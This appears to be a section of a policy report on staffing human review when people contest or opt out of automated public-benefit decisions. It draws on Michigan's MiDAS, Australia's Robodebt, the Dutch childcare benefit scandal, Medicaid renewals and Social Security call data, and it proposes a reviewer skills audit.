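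Contracts can leave essential knowledge with the vendor. If only the vendor's engineers know why the system treats a gap in employment as a warning sign, the deployer's reviewers can read the whole file and still not know whether the law requires that treatment or the vendor chose it. The assessor should ask the deployer's own staff to explain one refusal without contacting the vendor.

Some vendors also supply reviewers, which can add useful capacity. But if a scandal concerns the vendor's product, all its clients may ask for the same people in the same week. The contract should specify how many reviewers the client will get and how soon, because a promise of "reasonable support" doesn't commit the vendor to sending anyone. It should also let the client keep the rules and case records after the contract ends.

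### When AI leaves staff better prepared

People who work with AI can also become better at working without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that was introducing an assistant to suggest replies during chats. The number of problems agents resolved per hour rose by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among the less skilled and less experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it. This gain was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. Fewer new agents left, too, which matters to an office that loses reviewers faster than it can train them.

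These gains outlasted the suggestions, probably because the agents were still doing the whole job, talking to every customer and editing or ignoring suggestions as they saw fit. Caseworkers who never see the claims that software decides get no such training. Most of the benefit also went to beginners. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, so an office staffed mainly by veterans shouldn't expect much benefit.

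Unlike learning, time savings disappear when a person refuses the AI tool. Sánchez describes a Swedish mammography trial in which AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a screening programme reduced its radiologists' hours to match and a tenth of women then refused AI, it would need about 8 per cent more reading time, which overtime could probably cover. If all of them refused, it would need 79 per cent more. The programme would still be in a much better position than the benefits agency, because its radiologists would still read scans every day.

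AI can also free experts for hard cases, which keeps them in practice on the work that needs the most judgement. But this is of limited help in a surge, because the experts are already using the hours the AI saved for other work when the ordinary cases come back.

Human decisions may not have been very good before automation. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of American adult outpatients, some 12 million people a year, receive a wrong or missed diagnosis. So a person who refuses AI may get a worse decision even from a reviewer who has lost no skill. To detect deskilling, an assessor has to compare unaided work now with unaided work before automation. If the Swedish radiologists still found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women when working without AI, they would be as good as they were before they used it.

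### A short skills audit

The audit starts with a list of everyone the organisation says could take over decisions. For each person, the assessor records whether they are authorised to sign decisions, whether they learned the work before the AI arrived, when they last decided a case from the original papers, and how many such cases they decided in the past three months.

The assessor then tests a random selection of these people, including recent recruits, contractors and anyone the plan would borrow from another department. Managers should not choose who takes the test, because they would probably send their best people. The test should use a random sample of recent cases with the AI's scores removed. It should include straightforward approvals, since people with simple cases can opt out too. The assessor should also add some decisions that a tribunal later overturned. Two experienced reviewers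 from outside the team agree the right answers beforehand, also without seeing the scores, because marking staff against the AI's answers would only measure how often they agree with it.

If staff get about 85 per cent of 100 cases right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The test can therefore detect a large loss of ability in a team, but it would miss a small decline. For one person deciding 20 cases, the margin is about 16 points, so managers shouldn't use the test to rank individuals. Quality checks from before automation make the best comparison, if the organisation kept them.

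Some answers should worry an assessor even if the test goes well:

- The manager knows how many reviewers there are but cannot name them.
- The manager offers the staff's near-total agreement with the system as proof of their skill. It may equally be a sign of automation bias, which a later section covers.
- Nobody who joined after the system went live has ever decided a case without it.
- Reviewers ask what the score was before they open the file.

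The assessor should also time the test, then recalculate fallback capacity using the number of people who passed and their average time per case. Suppose the agency lists the 69 reviewers it would need for the four-week wave, but 17 of them can't decide cases alone. Losing that quarter of its reviewers cuts its fallback capacity by more than half, from 1,160 cases a week to 480, because the other 52 still have to handle 1,600 routine exceptions each week.

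## Learning from benefits systems that had to return cases to people

Unemployment officials in Michigan, the Australian welfare department and the Dutch tax authority have all had to undo tens of thousands of automated or partly automated decisions. None faced large numbers of people declining automated processing at once, so their experience is evidence by analogy. But auditors, courts and inquiries examined all three cases closely, and together the cases show what it takes to return many decisions to human reviewers at once.

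### Michigan: automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

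The agency removed the step in which an official judged whether someone had meant to deceive it. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, MiDAS worked without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases that went back as far as 2007. Press accounts say the agency also cut about 400 staff, roughly a third of its workforce, around the launch. Unemployment was falling, and federal funding falls with it, so the software may not explain all the cuts. The remaining staff were already stretched. In September 2014 the consultancy CSG reported that cases carried over from the old system made up 33 per cent of the agency's workload, and it expected that backlog to continue.

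Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, and that 93 per cent of those the state had re-examined by then were wrong. The state auditor had already found that fraud findings survived only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The appeals figure alone would be weak evidence, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the state's review did not depend on appeals.

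Many people could not have appealed in time. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had its own staff review more than 20,000 fully automatic fraud findings in 2016, then start on about 28,000 in which staff had played some part. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases in this second group, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, which makes someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven look as if they had been paid throughout.

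So nearly half of these findings were wrong even though a person had taken part in each one.

The agency expected to finish the remaining 13,500 or so cases in about three months, or roughly 1,070 a week. That would take 27 full-time staff at the pace of ordinary unemployment determinations, or about 107 at the pace of appeals, both well below the 400 posts it had cut. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later reported that in the final tally 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 with some human involvement. The rework ended about two years after the agency stopped making automatic findings, but compensation took longer. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people whose money it had seized.

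### Australia: one calculation for hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme to recover debts from people who had received benefits. According to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, it ran from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Officials had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips, but Robodebt passed that job to the recipient. If the person did not supply the details, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

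Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the second half, and reported everything correctly. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Removing the manual check allowed the department to send far more notices. It had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Many of these notices only opened an inquiry, and not all led to a debt. But even if people had queried them at the same rate as before, queries would have risen about fiftyfold. Staff who could investigate 20,000 cases a year could take back about 385 a week, a coverage ratio of 1.9 per cent, which is almost the same as the invented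 agency's.

The pressure showed first on the phone lines of Centrelink, the government's benefits service, where callers heard a busy signal about 55 million times in 2016–17, up from about 29 million the year before. These figures count every redial and cover all of Centrelink's business, so Robodebt does not account for the whole rise. But Robodebt's early letters made the problem worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that they had left out the dedicated helpline's number, so people with questions had to join the general queue.

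Some people got an independent decision. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. Each ruling corrected one person's debt and left the calculation in place for everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019.

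By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). In 2020 it began refunding the averaged debts in bulk, including sums that some people may have owed, rather than asking staff to work out what each person owed. Individual reviews would have kept about 800 staff busy for a year at 10 reviews a week each, the pace of American unemployment appeals, and many of the old payslips would have been hard to find. This kind of group remedy, which a later section discusses as a policy, is the main reason Australia never had a reassessment backlog like the Dutch one.

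The first Robodebt class action settled in 2020 for about A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The 2023 Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also counted the costs of running the scheme, hiring experts to repair it and holding inquiries into it, according to a summary of the Royal Commission, and judged the forecast savings unreal. After the inquiry, the responsible minister told AAP that the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs (*Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*).

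### The Netherlands: reassessing every parent

The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly treating parents as fraudsters and demanding that they repay childcare benefit, sometimes in full because of a small error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes one of its tools, a risk classification model that scored applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. An official had to review each flagged case by hand, but the system gave no reason for the score, according to Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Unlike Michigan, the tax authority kept human review, but it did not give reviewers the information they needed to make that review useful.

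In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. Anyone who believed they qualified could apply until the end of 2023. A new organisation, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), gave each applicant a personal case handler, who reconstructed what had happened year by year and wrote down the parent's own account. The finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), tracks the queue.

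| Date | Applied | Assessed | Waiting | Assessed per week since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 29,718 | – |
| 2 December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 | 110 |
| 30 December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 | 269 |
| 31 December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 | 277 |
| 31 December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 11,772 | 432 |
| 31 December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 | 225 |

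At its 2021 pace, UHT would have needed nearly eight years to clear the backlog of 44,158 people waiting that December, even if nobody else had applied. It cleared the backlog in about four years because by 2024 it was working roughly four times as fast. The totals include 9,062 people who gave up the full assessment, some because they already had their €30,000. UHT took about three years to reach that speed, and most applicants had arrived in the first of those years.

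UHT also ran a quick initial check so that it could pay some parents early. The full assessment later identified 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed. If UHT had relied on the quick check alone, it would have finished much sooner but turned away these parents, who made up a third of the 43,753 it eventually recognised. The ministry says the full assessment allowed more time, more information and more room for the parent's story.

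#### The rework created its own queue

Parents who disagreed with a reassessment could object to it. By the end of 2025, UHT had received 19,903 objections to its various decisions and completed 11,200. It completed 5,597 of these in 2025, about 50 per cent more than in 2024, but received 5,713 new ones that year, so the backlog grew slightly, to 8,703. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, UHT upheld 37 per cent at least in part.

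Late decisions created further work. A Dutch applicant with an overdue decision can send the authority a notice of default, which may entitle them to a penalty payment, and can then go to court. By the end of 2025, UHT had ruled on 50,524 of these notices, nearly three for every four parents it had assessed, and paid €59 million in penalties. Parents had also filed almost 24,000 court cases over late decisions. The penalties were meant to shorten the queue as well as compensate people for waiting, but staff had to process them while the queue kept growing.

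UHT had 1,889 full-time staff at the end of 2025, only 4 per cent below its authorised number. The worst shortage was of senior lawyers, and the ministry reports that its efforts to recruit them had "minimal" effect. The benefits office with fifty people who can read cases but only three who can sign decisions has the same problem.

#### Attempts to go faster

From February to September 2025, a team from an outside company handled objections as an experiment. This did not speed up the work because of computer problems and difficulties in communicating and handing over cases, so the ministry ended the experiment. This should worry an organisation whose surge plan relies on a contractor, since UHT had months to make the arrangement work.

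Phoning parents was cheaper and worked better. Some parents had asked for a "personal file" containing nearly every document about every benefit they had received, and these files took so long to compile that most of the requests sat in a queue. In 2025 UHT staff began calling these parents, which they could have done years earlier. About a third wanted a shorter file, and most of the others no longer wanted anything.

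Parents whose losses exceeded the standard compensation could claim for additional damage, such as a lost home or business. A special commission assessed these claims one by one. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that the commission would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish. In her July 2026 letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), she conceded that the system had not been scalable enough to help so many people on time, and so had not complied with the law.

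According to another letter from Ministerie van Financiën, the ministry has followed an independent commission's advice from January 2025 and moved parents to two routes that use standard amounts for common kinds of loss. In one, parents tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. In the other, MijnHerstel, they enter their losses on a website and officials make an offer. The ministry's plan for 2025 allowed for 14,000 settlements through SGH, but SGH completed just over 1,300.

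Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose the SGH route, although MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long. The ministry had hoped more parents would choose the faster route. People a bureaucracy has already misjudged may care more about being heard than about speed, and a deployer could similarly overestimate how many people will accept a quick online review.

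#### Where it stood in late 2026

SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It had about 7,250 requests in July. At 300 a month, those alone would take until mid-2028. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a parliamentary question that cites the newspaper Trouw, Moinat (2026) said claimants waited 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

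About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on additional damage when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled on 2 December. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) explains that the benefits authority could not tell the court how long such claims generally take. The court therefore applied the statutory two-week deadline, while acknowledging that it was unrealistic, and set the penalty for missing it at zero until June 2027. It reasoned that penalties could not speed up the decisions and were making matters worse. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that two lower courts had continued to impose penalties, arguing that without them parents had no way to get a decision.

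The case is discouraging because both arguments are sound. A deadline doesn't produce decisions when an authority lacks the people to make them, but removing the penalty takes away the only pressure on the authority to find those people.

More claims may follow. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable in November for harm to the children of one affected parent. UHT knows of about 122,700 children of affected parents and has already paid most of them a fixed sum, but the ruling concerns damages.

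The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation from 2020 to 2028. The basic compensation for parents had cost a little over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a reply to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The rest covers administration as well as additional damage, cancelled debts, payments to children and help from local councils.

The accuracy of the reassessments is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources close to the process, that UHT had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and that this had delayed help for real victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the story). Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the records NRC relied on show that the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not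 whether or how the parent answered. She added that finding out would require repeating every assessment, which she refused to do because it was not practicable and would cause great distress. The true number is therefore unlikely to be established, and other agencies that redo decisions in a hurry will rarely get a chance to correct them later.

### Why the errors arrived together

Automated errors tend to come to light together because one rule produces all of them. If 5 per cent of the invented agency's 20,000 weekly decisions are wrong, 1,000 people a week have grounds to complain. When the errors come from 500 caseworkers, each making mistakes for their own reasons, those people find out at different times. But if one faulty rule causes all the errors and a court strikes it down after a year, 52,000 people learn on the same day that the decisions in their cases were wrong. The agency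 can spare 400 reviews a week, so reviewing every case would take two and a half years.

Both offices have the same error rate, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference between them. The shared rule makes people's requests correlated, in the sense used earlier for estimating surges.

People whose decisions were correct will also ask for human review. By the end of 2025, UHT had completed 69,218 cases and recognised 43,753 parents as victims, so it handled about 16 cases for every 10 victims it recognised. The offer of €30,000 certainly attracted some of the other applicants. But people who hear that a system has failed thousands cannot easily tell whether they are among them, and asking for a review is the sensible way to find out. The agency also cannot use the discredited system to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. Demand for human review therefore peaks when trust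 in the system collapses, and by then several years of errors may have built up.

Officials who follow the same wrong instruction make the same mistake, just as software does, as the averaged wages in Michigan's part-staffed cases suggest. Automation increases the volume of cases and leaves fewer people in a position to notice an error before it affects many of them.

For each rule in its system, a deployer can count in advance the people the rule has turned down who could still challenge the decision. The largest count is a reasonable starting point for estimating the severe rate. The deployer should also record the reason for every reversal on review. Reversals that mostly share one cause are a warning, as they were in Michigan and, for years, at Australia's tribunal. A deployer that sees this pattern should check everyone else the same rule affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

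### Where the comparison with opt-outs fails

The people in these cases were contesting decisions that had taken their money, and many stood to get thousands back. Someone who declines AI processing on principle may gain nothing and wait longer for an answer. The share of people who came forward in the Netherlands is therefore no guide to how many applicants would opt out of a system that works.

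Reassessing an old decision also takes far longer than making a new one. UHT had about 1,900 staff in 2025 but never averaged more than 432 assessments a week in any year, whereas the invented agency's 50 caseworkers complete 2,000 reviews a week. UHT's staff had much other work, including objections, files and payments to children, but most of the gap comes from having to piece together events from many years ago. A person who opts out today has a current application and may have current payslips, so the Dutch figures would badly overstate the staff needed to review her case.

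The cases also show little about AI. Robodebt used simple division, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage records. The Dutch risk model learned from data, but it was only one of several causes, and the criteria UHT uses to recognise victims include officials' actions, such as demanding too many documents or cutting off benefits after the slightest irregularity. None of this is evidence that staff had lost the ability to decide unaided. Deep staff cuts accompanied the software only in Michigan, so only that case supports the argument that automation removes the people needed to take the work back.

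More reviewers would not have prevented the harm caused by bad law and policy, because human review helps only if the reviewer may depart from the rule that caused the problem. Robodebt's calculation did not comply with the Social Security Act, as APRA (2024) notes in its overview of the Royal Commission's report, so a careful official applying it would have produced the same unlawful debt. In the Netherlands, the courts themselves upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019, when the Council of State began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, concluded that the failings involved all branches of government (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021).

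A wave of opt-outs could in one respect be harder to deal with than Australia's debt cases. Australia settled hundreds of thousands of those cases by cancelling the debts and refunding everyone, so nobody had to examine a file. If 10,000 people apply for a benefit and want a person to decide, somebody has to read each application unless the agency pays them all.

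## Learning from surges in demand for benefits staff

Benefits offices can run short of staff even when nobody objects to a computer's decision. When a policy changes, millions of people may have to renew a benefit or ask about one, and more of them may need help from a person than the office can serve. There are published figures on this for Medicaid, Social Security and Medicare Advantage. These figures are evidence by analogy, because few of the people involved were refusing automation. The offices were also often automating while short of money, and the figures don't always show which caused the delays.

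### Renewing everyone's Medicaid

Medicaid is public health insurance for low-income Americans, run by the states and partly funded by the federal government. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to stop removing people, and enrolment in Medicaid and a related children's programme rose from 71 million to 94 million. In April 2023 states began checking everyone's eligibility again.

A state must first try to renew a person's coverage using data it can already get, such as the income recorded in a food assistance file. If the data show that the person qualifies, the state renews the coverage automatically. Otherwise, the state asks the person for information, and a person who does not reply loses coverage, even if they are still eligible. Officials call this loss of coverage a procedural disenrolment.

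States had completed 89 million of these checks by September 2024, and 26.8 million ended in disenrolment, according to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 70 per cent of the disenrolments were procedural, so nearly 19 million happened without anyone establishing that the person was ineligible. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, which Tolbert and Corallo (2024) wrote for the health research organisation KFF, used slightly earlier data and similarly found that over 25 million people had been removed, 69 per cent of them for procedural reasons.

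Calls to state Medicaid call centres rose 54 per cent, from 7.1 million in April 2023 to 10.9 million in August. *State Reported Medicaid Unwinding Data* (2024), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports that the national average wait peaked at just over 13 minutes. But the average wait peaked at more than 30 minutes in 14 states, and at 72 minutes in one of them. In 20 states, more than 30 per cent of callers gave up in the worst month. These figures are better for following one state over time than for ranking states, because states count calls differently and some of their call centres also serve other programmes.

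Procedural disenrolments also created more work, because an office that removed an eligible person for not returning a form often had to process the same person again as a new applicant. Applications regularly jumped after a month with many procedural disenrolments, according to *Unwinding Watch*, a log kept by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that campaigns for such programmes. Applications from the main income-based groups rose from 4.7 million in the first quarter of 2023 to 6.4 million in the second quarter of 2024. In February 2024, 15 per cent of decisions on these applications took longer than the 45 days that federal rules allow.

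KFF Health News reported that families were also waiting for food and cash assistance because their applications had been delayed or lost, or because they couldn't get through to overwhelmed call centres. An organisation that plans to borrow staff from another service during a surge should expect a queue to form in that service too.

### Where automation reduced the need for staff

According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, states increased the automated share of all renewals due from about 30 per cent at the start to over 55 per cent by June 2024. The number that needed a form therefore fell from about 70 in every 100 to fewer than 45.

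In all, states automatically renewed benefits for 37.6 million people. If we assume each renewal would otherwise have taken a caseworker half an hour, automation saved about 19 million hours, or nearly 11,000 staff years. Without it, the queues would probably have been much longer.

States that automated more of their renewals tended to remove fewer people. GAO found that in five of the six states with the lowest disenrolment rates, more than 65 per cent of renewals were automatic. North Carolina automated at least 90 per cent and disenrolled 13 per cent of the people it checked, while Texas automated at most 11 per cent and disenrolled more than half. Texas was also repeatedly among the states with the most late applications. In *Medicaid "Unwinding" Data Show Persistent Delays for Families*, the advocacy coalition Cover Texas Now blames the state's delays on its reliance on manual work.

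But these states differed in other ways. North Carolina widened eligibility in 2023, so more of its enrollees still qualified. Maine had the lowest disenrolment rate, 8 per cent, partly because it stopped procedural disenrolments for a year. Pennsylvania automated as little as Texas but was not among the five states that removed more than half. The federal reports don't compare states' caseworker numbers, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from automation and how much from staffing.

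Automated systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia wrongly checked eligibility by household instead of by person, so a child could be denied automatic renewal because a parent earned too much. The federal Medicaid agency told those states to restore coverage to at least 500,000 people.

Automatic renewal reduces the demand for human review mainly because the software can only approve. If it cannot confirm that someone qualifies, the state has to ask them for more information. MiDAS and Robodebt automated accusations, which gave people a reason to seek human review. Someone whose insurance continues without a form has little to contest, unless they object to the data matching itself. Even so, if a state automated 55 per cent of renewals and cut its staff to match, the remaining staff would have more than twice as many cases to handle if the data link failed.

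### Missouri's missing caseworkers

Missouri had some of the worst delays. *'Worse than people can imagine'* (Route Fifty, 2023) reports that federal officials wrote to the state in August 2023 about an average phone wait of 48 minutes, the longest KFF Health News found in its review of such letters. That December, the backlog of applications passed 45,000 and the average low-income applicant was waiting 36 days (KCUR, 2024).

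The state's social services agency has 1,000 fewer front-line workers than it had about a decade ago, and more than twice as many people enrolled in Medicaid and food assistance. Its director, Jessica Bax, said the agency had expected new eligibility systems to make it more efficient, but "many of those did not come to fruition" (KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*). This supports the argument that automation removes spare staff, although much of the automation promised here never worked. It isn't clear how many of the 1,000 posts were lost because managers expected savings from software and how many because money was short.

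### Florida's half a million second chances

People who lose Medicaid can ask for a fair hearing, at which an official reconsiders the decision. States generally have 90 days to finish a hearing, but some fall behind. Kentucky Health Benefit Exchange's *Unwinding Monthly Report* (2026) lists 235 hearings pending for more than 90 days in February 2026, while West Virginia DHHR's *CMS Unwinding Monthly Renewal Report* (2024) lists one in November 2024. Good national totals are hard to find, and a low count may mean either that a state decides hearings quickly or that few people ask for them.

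In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Florida's notices ending coverage on income grounds were unconstitutional because they did not explain the decision well enough for people to judge whether it was right and whether to appeal. The National Health Law Program, one of the groups that brought the case, adds in its *Chianne D Case Explainer* (2026) that the court rejected the state's argument that people could get the missing information elsewhere. Callers to the state's call centre often waited more than an hour, and its staff were untrained. WLRN (2026) reported that the centre received over 1.9 million calls in April 2024, and that more than 1.38 million callers asked for an agent.

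The judge ordered the state to send new notices to the people affected, who could then request hearings. In Florida Agency for Health Care Administration and Florida Department of Children and Families' *Defendants' Notice of Compliance* (2026), the state said it had sent the notices by 1 May. An appeals court upheld the ruling in November. According to WUSF (2026), 497,918 people lost coverage on income grounds in the year to March 2024 and had not regained it by then. Few organisations have had to offer human review to so many people at once, and the court-ordered progress reports on the hearings should help to estimate a severe rate.

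If 5 per cent of those people asked for a hearing and each hearing took 199 minutes of staff time, the median for an unemployment appeal, Florida would need about 195 full-time staff to finish within 90 days. The state reduced its other work by suspending all income-based terminations of this kind of coverage from 23 February until it had new notices ready.

### Social Security's phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American retirement and disability benefits, lost phone staff in the year to September 2025 while calls surged and it expanded its automated service. In early 2025 callers asked about a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 the year before, partly through a conversational AI agent that answers 74 common questions. The SSA counted responses instead of calls until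 April 2025, which may exaggerate the increase. These figures come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), which also tracks staff and waiting times by month.

| Month | Callers served (millions) | Phone staff | Published average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4.6 | 4,672 | 12.7 |
| January 2025 | 7.1 | 4,518 | 29.7 |
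| March 2025 | 7.7 | 4,361 | 19.7 |
| May 2025 | 5.1 | 4,099 | 11.6 |
| June 2025 | 4.9 | 4,052 | 13.3 |
| July 2025 | 5.3 | 5,032 | 7.5 |
| September 2025 | 5.1 | 4,899 | 7.0 |

In May the SSA served more callers than in October, with 12 per cent fewer phone staff and a slightly shorter published wait, so the new system probably helped. The wait then nearly halved between June and July, even though the SSA served more callers, but in July it also began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line. The auditors credit both the technology and the staff changes but did not measure how much each contributed.

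Employees who answer the national line do none of their field office work that day. The SSA told the auditors that it had found no major problems at the offices as a result, but the auditors did not check. It is unclear, then, whether the SSA had spare staff or shortened phone waits by making office visitors wait longer.

#### What the published wait leaves out

The published figure is the average time callers spend on hold before they speak to an employee. If a caller accepts the first offer of a callback, the SSA counts the wait as zero. Of the 33 million calls employees handled during the year, 23.8 million were callbacks, for which people waited an average of 109 minutes. Including that time raises the year's average wait from 15 minutes to about 93. Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than holding, but it still delays an answer for someone with an urgent problem.

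The average also excludes people who never got through. About 25 million calls ended without service because the caller gave up or missed the callback, the lines were full, or the SSA did not call back in time. The SSA cancelled any callbacks still pending at the end of the day, and those people had to start again.

The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that auditors had found its figures accurate and its service clearly better. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) emphasised the longer waits that the average didn't reflect, and noted that the SSA had removed callback times from its public website that summer. The SSA calculated its average correctly, but callers can't tell from it how long they will wait to speak to someone. A deployer offering human review should measure the whole time from the request to the decision.

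The number of calls handled by automation also doesn't measure how many callers got what they needed. The SSA surveys people after they speak to an employee, but callers who use only the automated service don't get that survey. If employees had handled a tenth of that year's automated calls at their average pace, the SSA would have needed about 480 more employees. Simple questions take less time than most calls, so the number would probably be lower.

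### Medicaid work requirements from January 2027

The next surge is due to begin on 1 January 2027. From then, 42 states and the District of Columbia must require many adults on Medicaid to show that they earn at least $580 a month or spend 80 hours a month on work or another qualifying activity, unless they are exempt. States must also check these adults' eligibility every six months, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. Most states now check once a year.

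Official and independent forecasts estimate how many people will lose insurance, which is a poor guide to staff workload. The Congressional Budget Office expects the two changes to leave 6 million more people uninsured by 2034. It did not separate out the administrative costs, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Implementing Costly Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). Manatt Health's *CMS' Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* estimates that 2.8 million people will lose Medicaid coverage in fiscal 2027, rising to 9.2 million by 2034. Someone who phones repeatedly and keeps their coverage creates far more work than someone who drops out without contacting the office.

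Simple arithmetic is more useful for staffing. If a state automates a share *a* of its renewals, staff must handle the remaining 1 − *a*. If renewals double, the state can keep the manual caseload constant only by raising the automated share to (1 + *a*)/2. A state that now automates 55 per cent would have to reach 77.5 per cent. That could be difficult, because wage records may confirm a job but will not show that someone volunteers or cares for a relative.

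States' plans suggest that they expect more manual work. New York told KFF Health News that it needed 80 more employees, costing $6.2 million, and Maine wanted 90. Pennsylvania already had nearly 400 vacancies in its county offices. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Missouri asked for over $12 million for the equivalent of about 120 more staff, and about $33 million for technology. New staff need months of training, so those hired in the autumn may not be ready by January.

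Some states already have long delays. In December 2025 about 30 per cent of applications in Georgia took more than 45 days, and callers in Hawaii waited over three hours. Georgia has had its own work requirement since 2023, and Good Morning America carried a report that linked it to slow processing and described a couple who waited more than 120 days for their Medicaid cards. But Georgia introduced the requirement during the mass renewals, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

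Many states will also depend on the same contractor, Maximus, which provides services such as call centres in 17 of the states that expanded Medicaid. Many of those states will start the same checks in January.

### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, mostly successful

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of the 52.8 million requests they decided that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The data do not show which denials involved AI, so they are evidence of how many people seek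 review regardless of how the decision was made.

Suppose an appeal takes one hour of a reviewer's time and a reviewer works 1,728 hours a year, as in the unemployment offices discussed earlier. The insurers would need 273 full-time reviewers between them to keep up with appeals. If they employed 341, those reviewers would be busy 80 per cent of the time.

| Share of denials appealed | Appeals a year | Reviewers needed | Growth in backlog per year with 341 reviewers |
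|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 per cent (2024) | 471,500 | 273 | None |
| 23 per cent (double) | 943,000 | 546 | 354,000 |
| 50 per cent | 2,050,000 | 1,186 | 1,461,000 |

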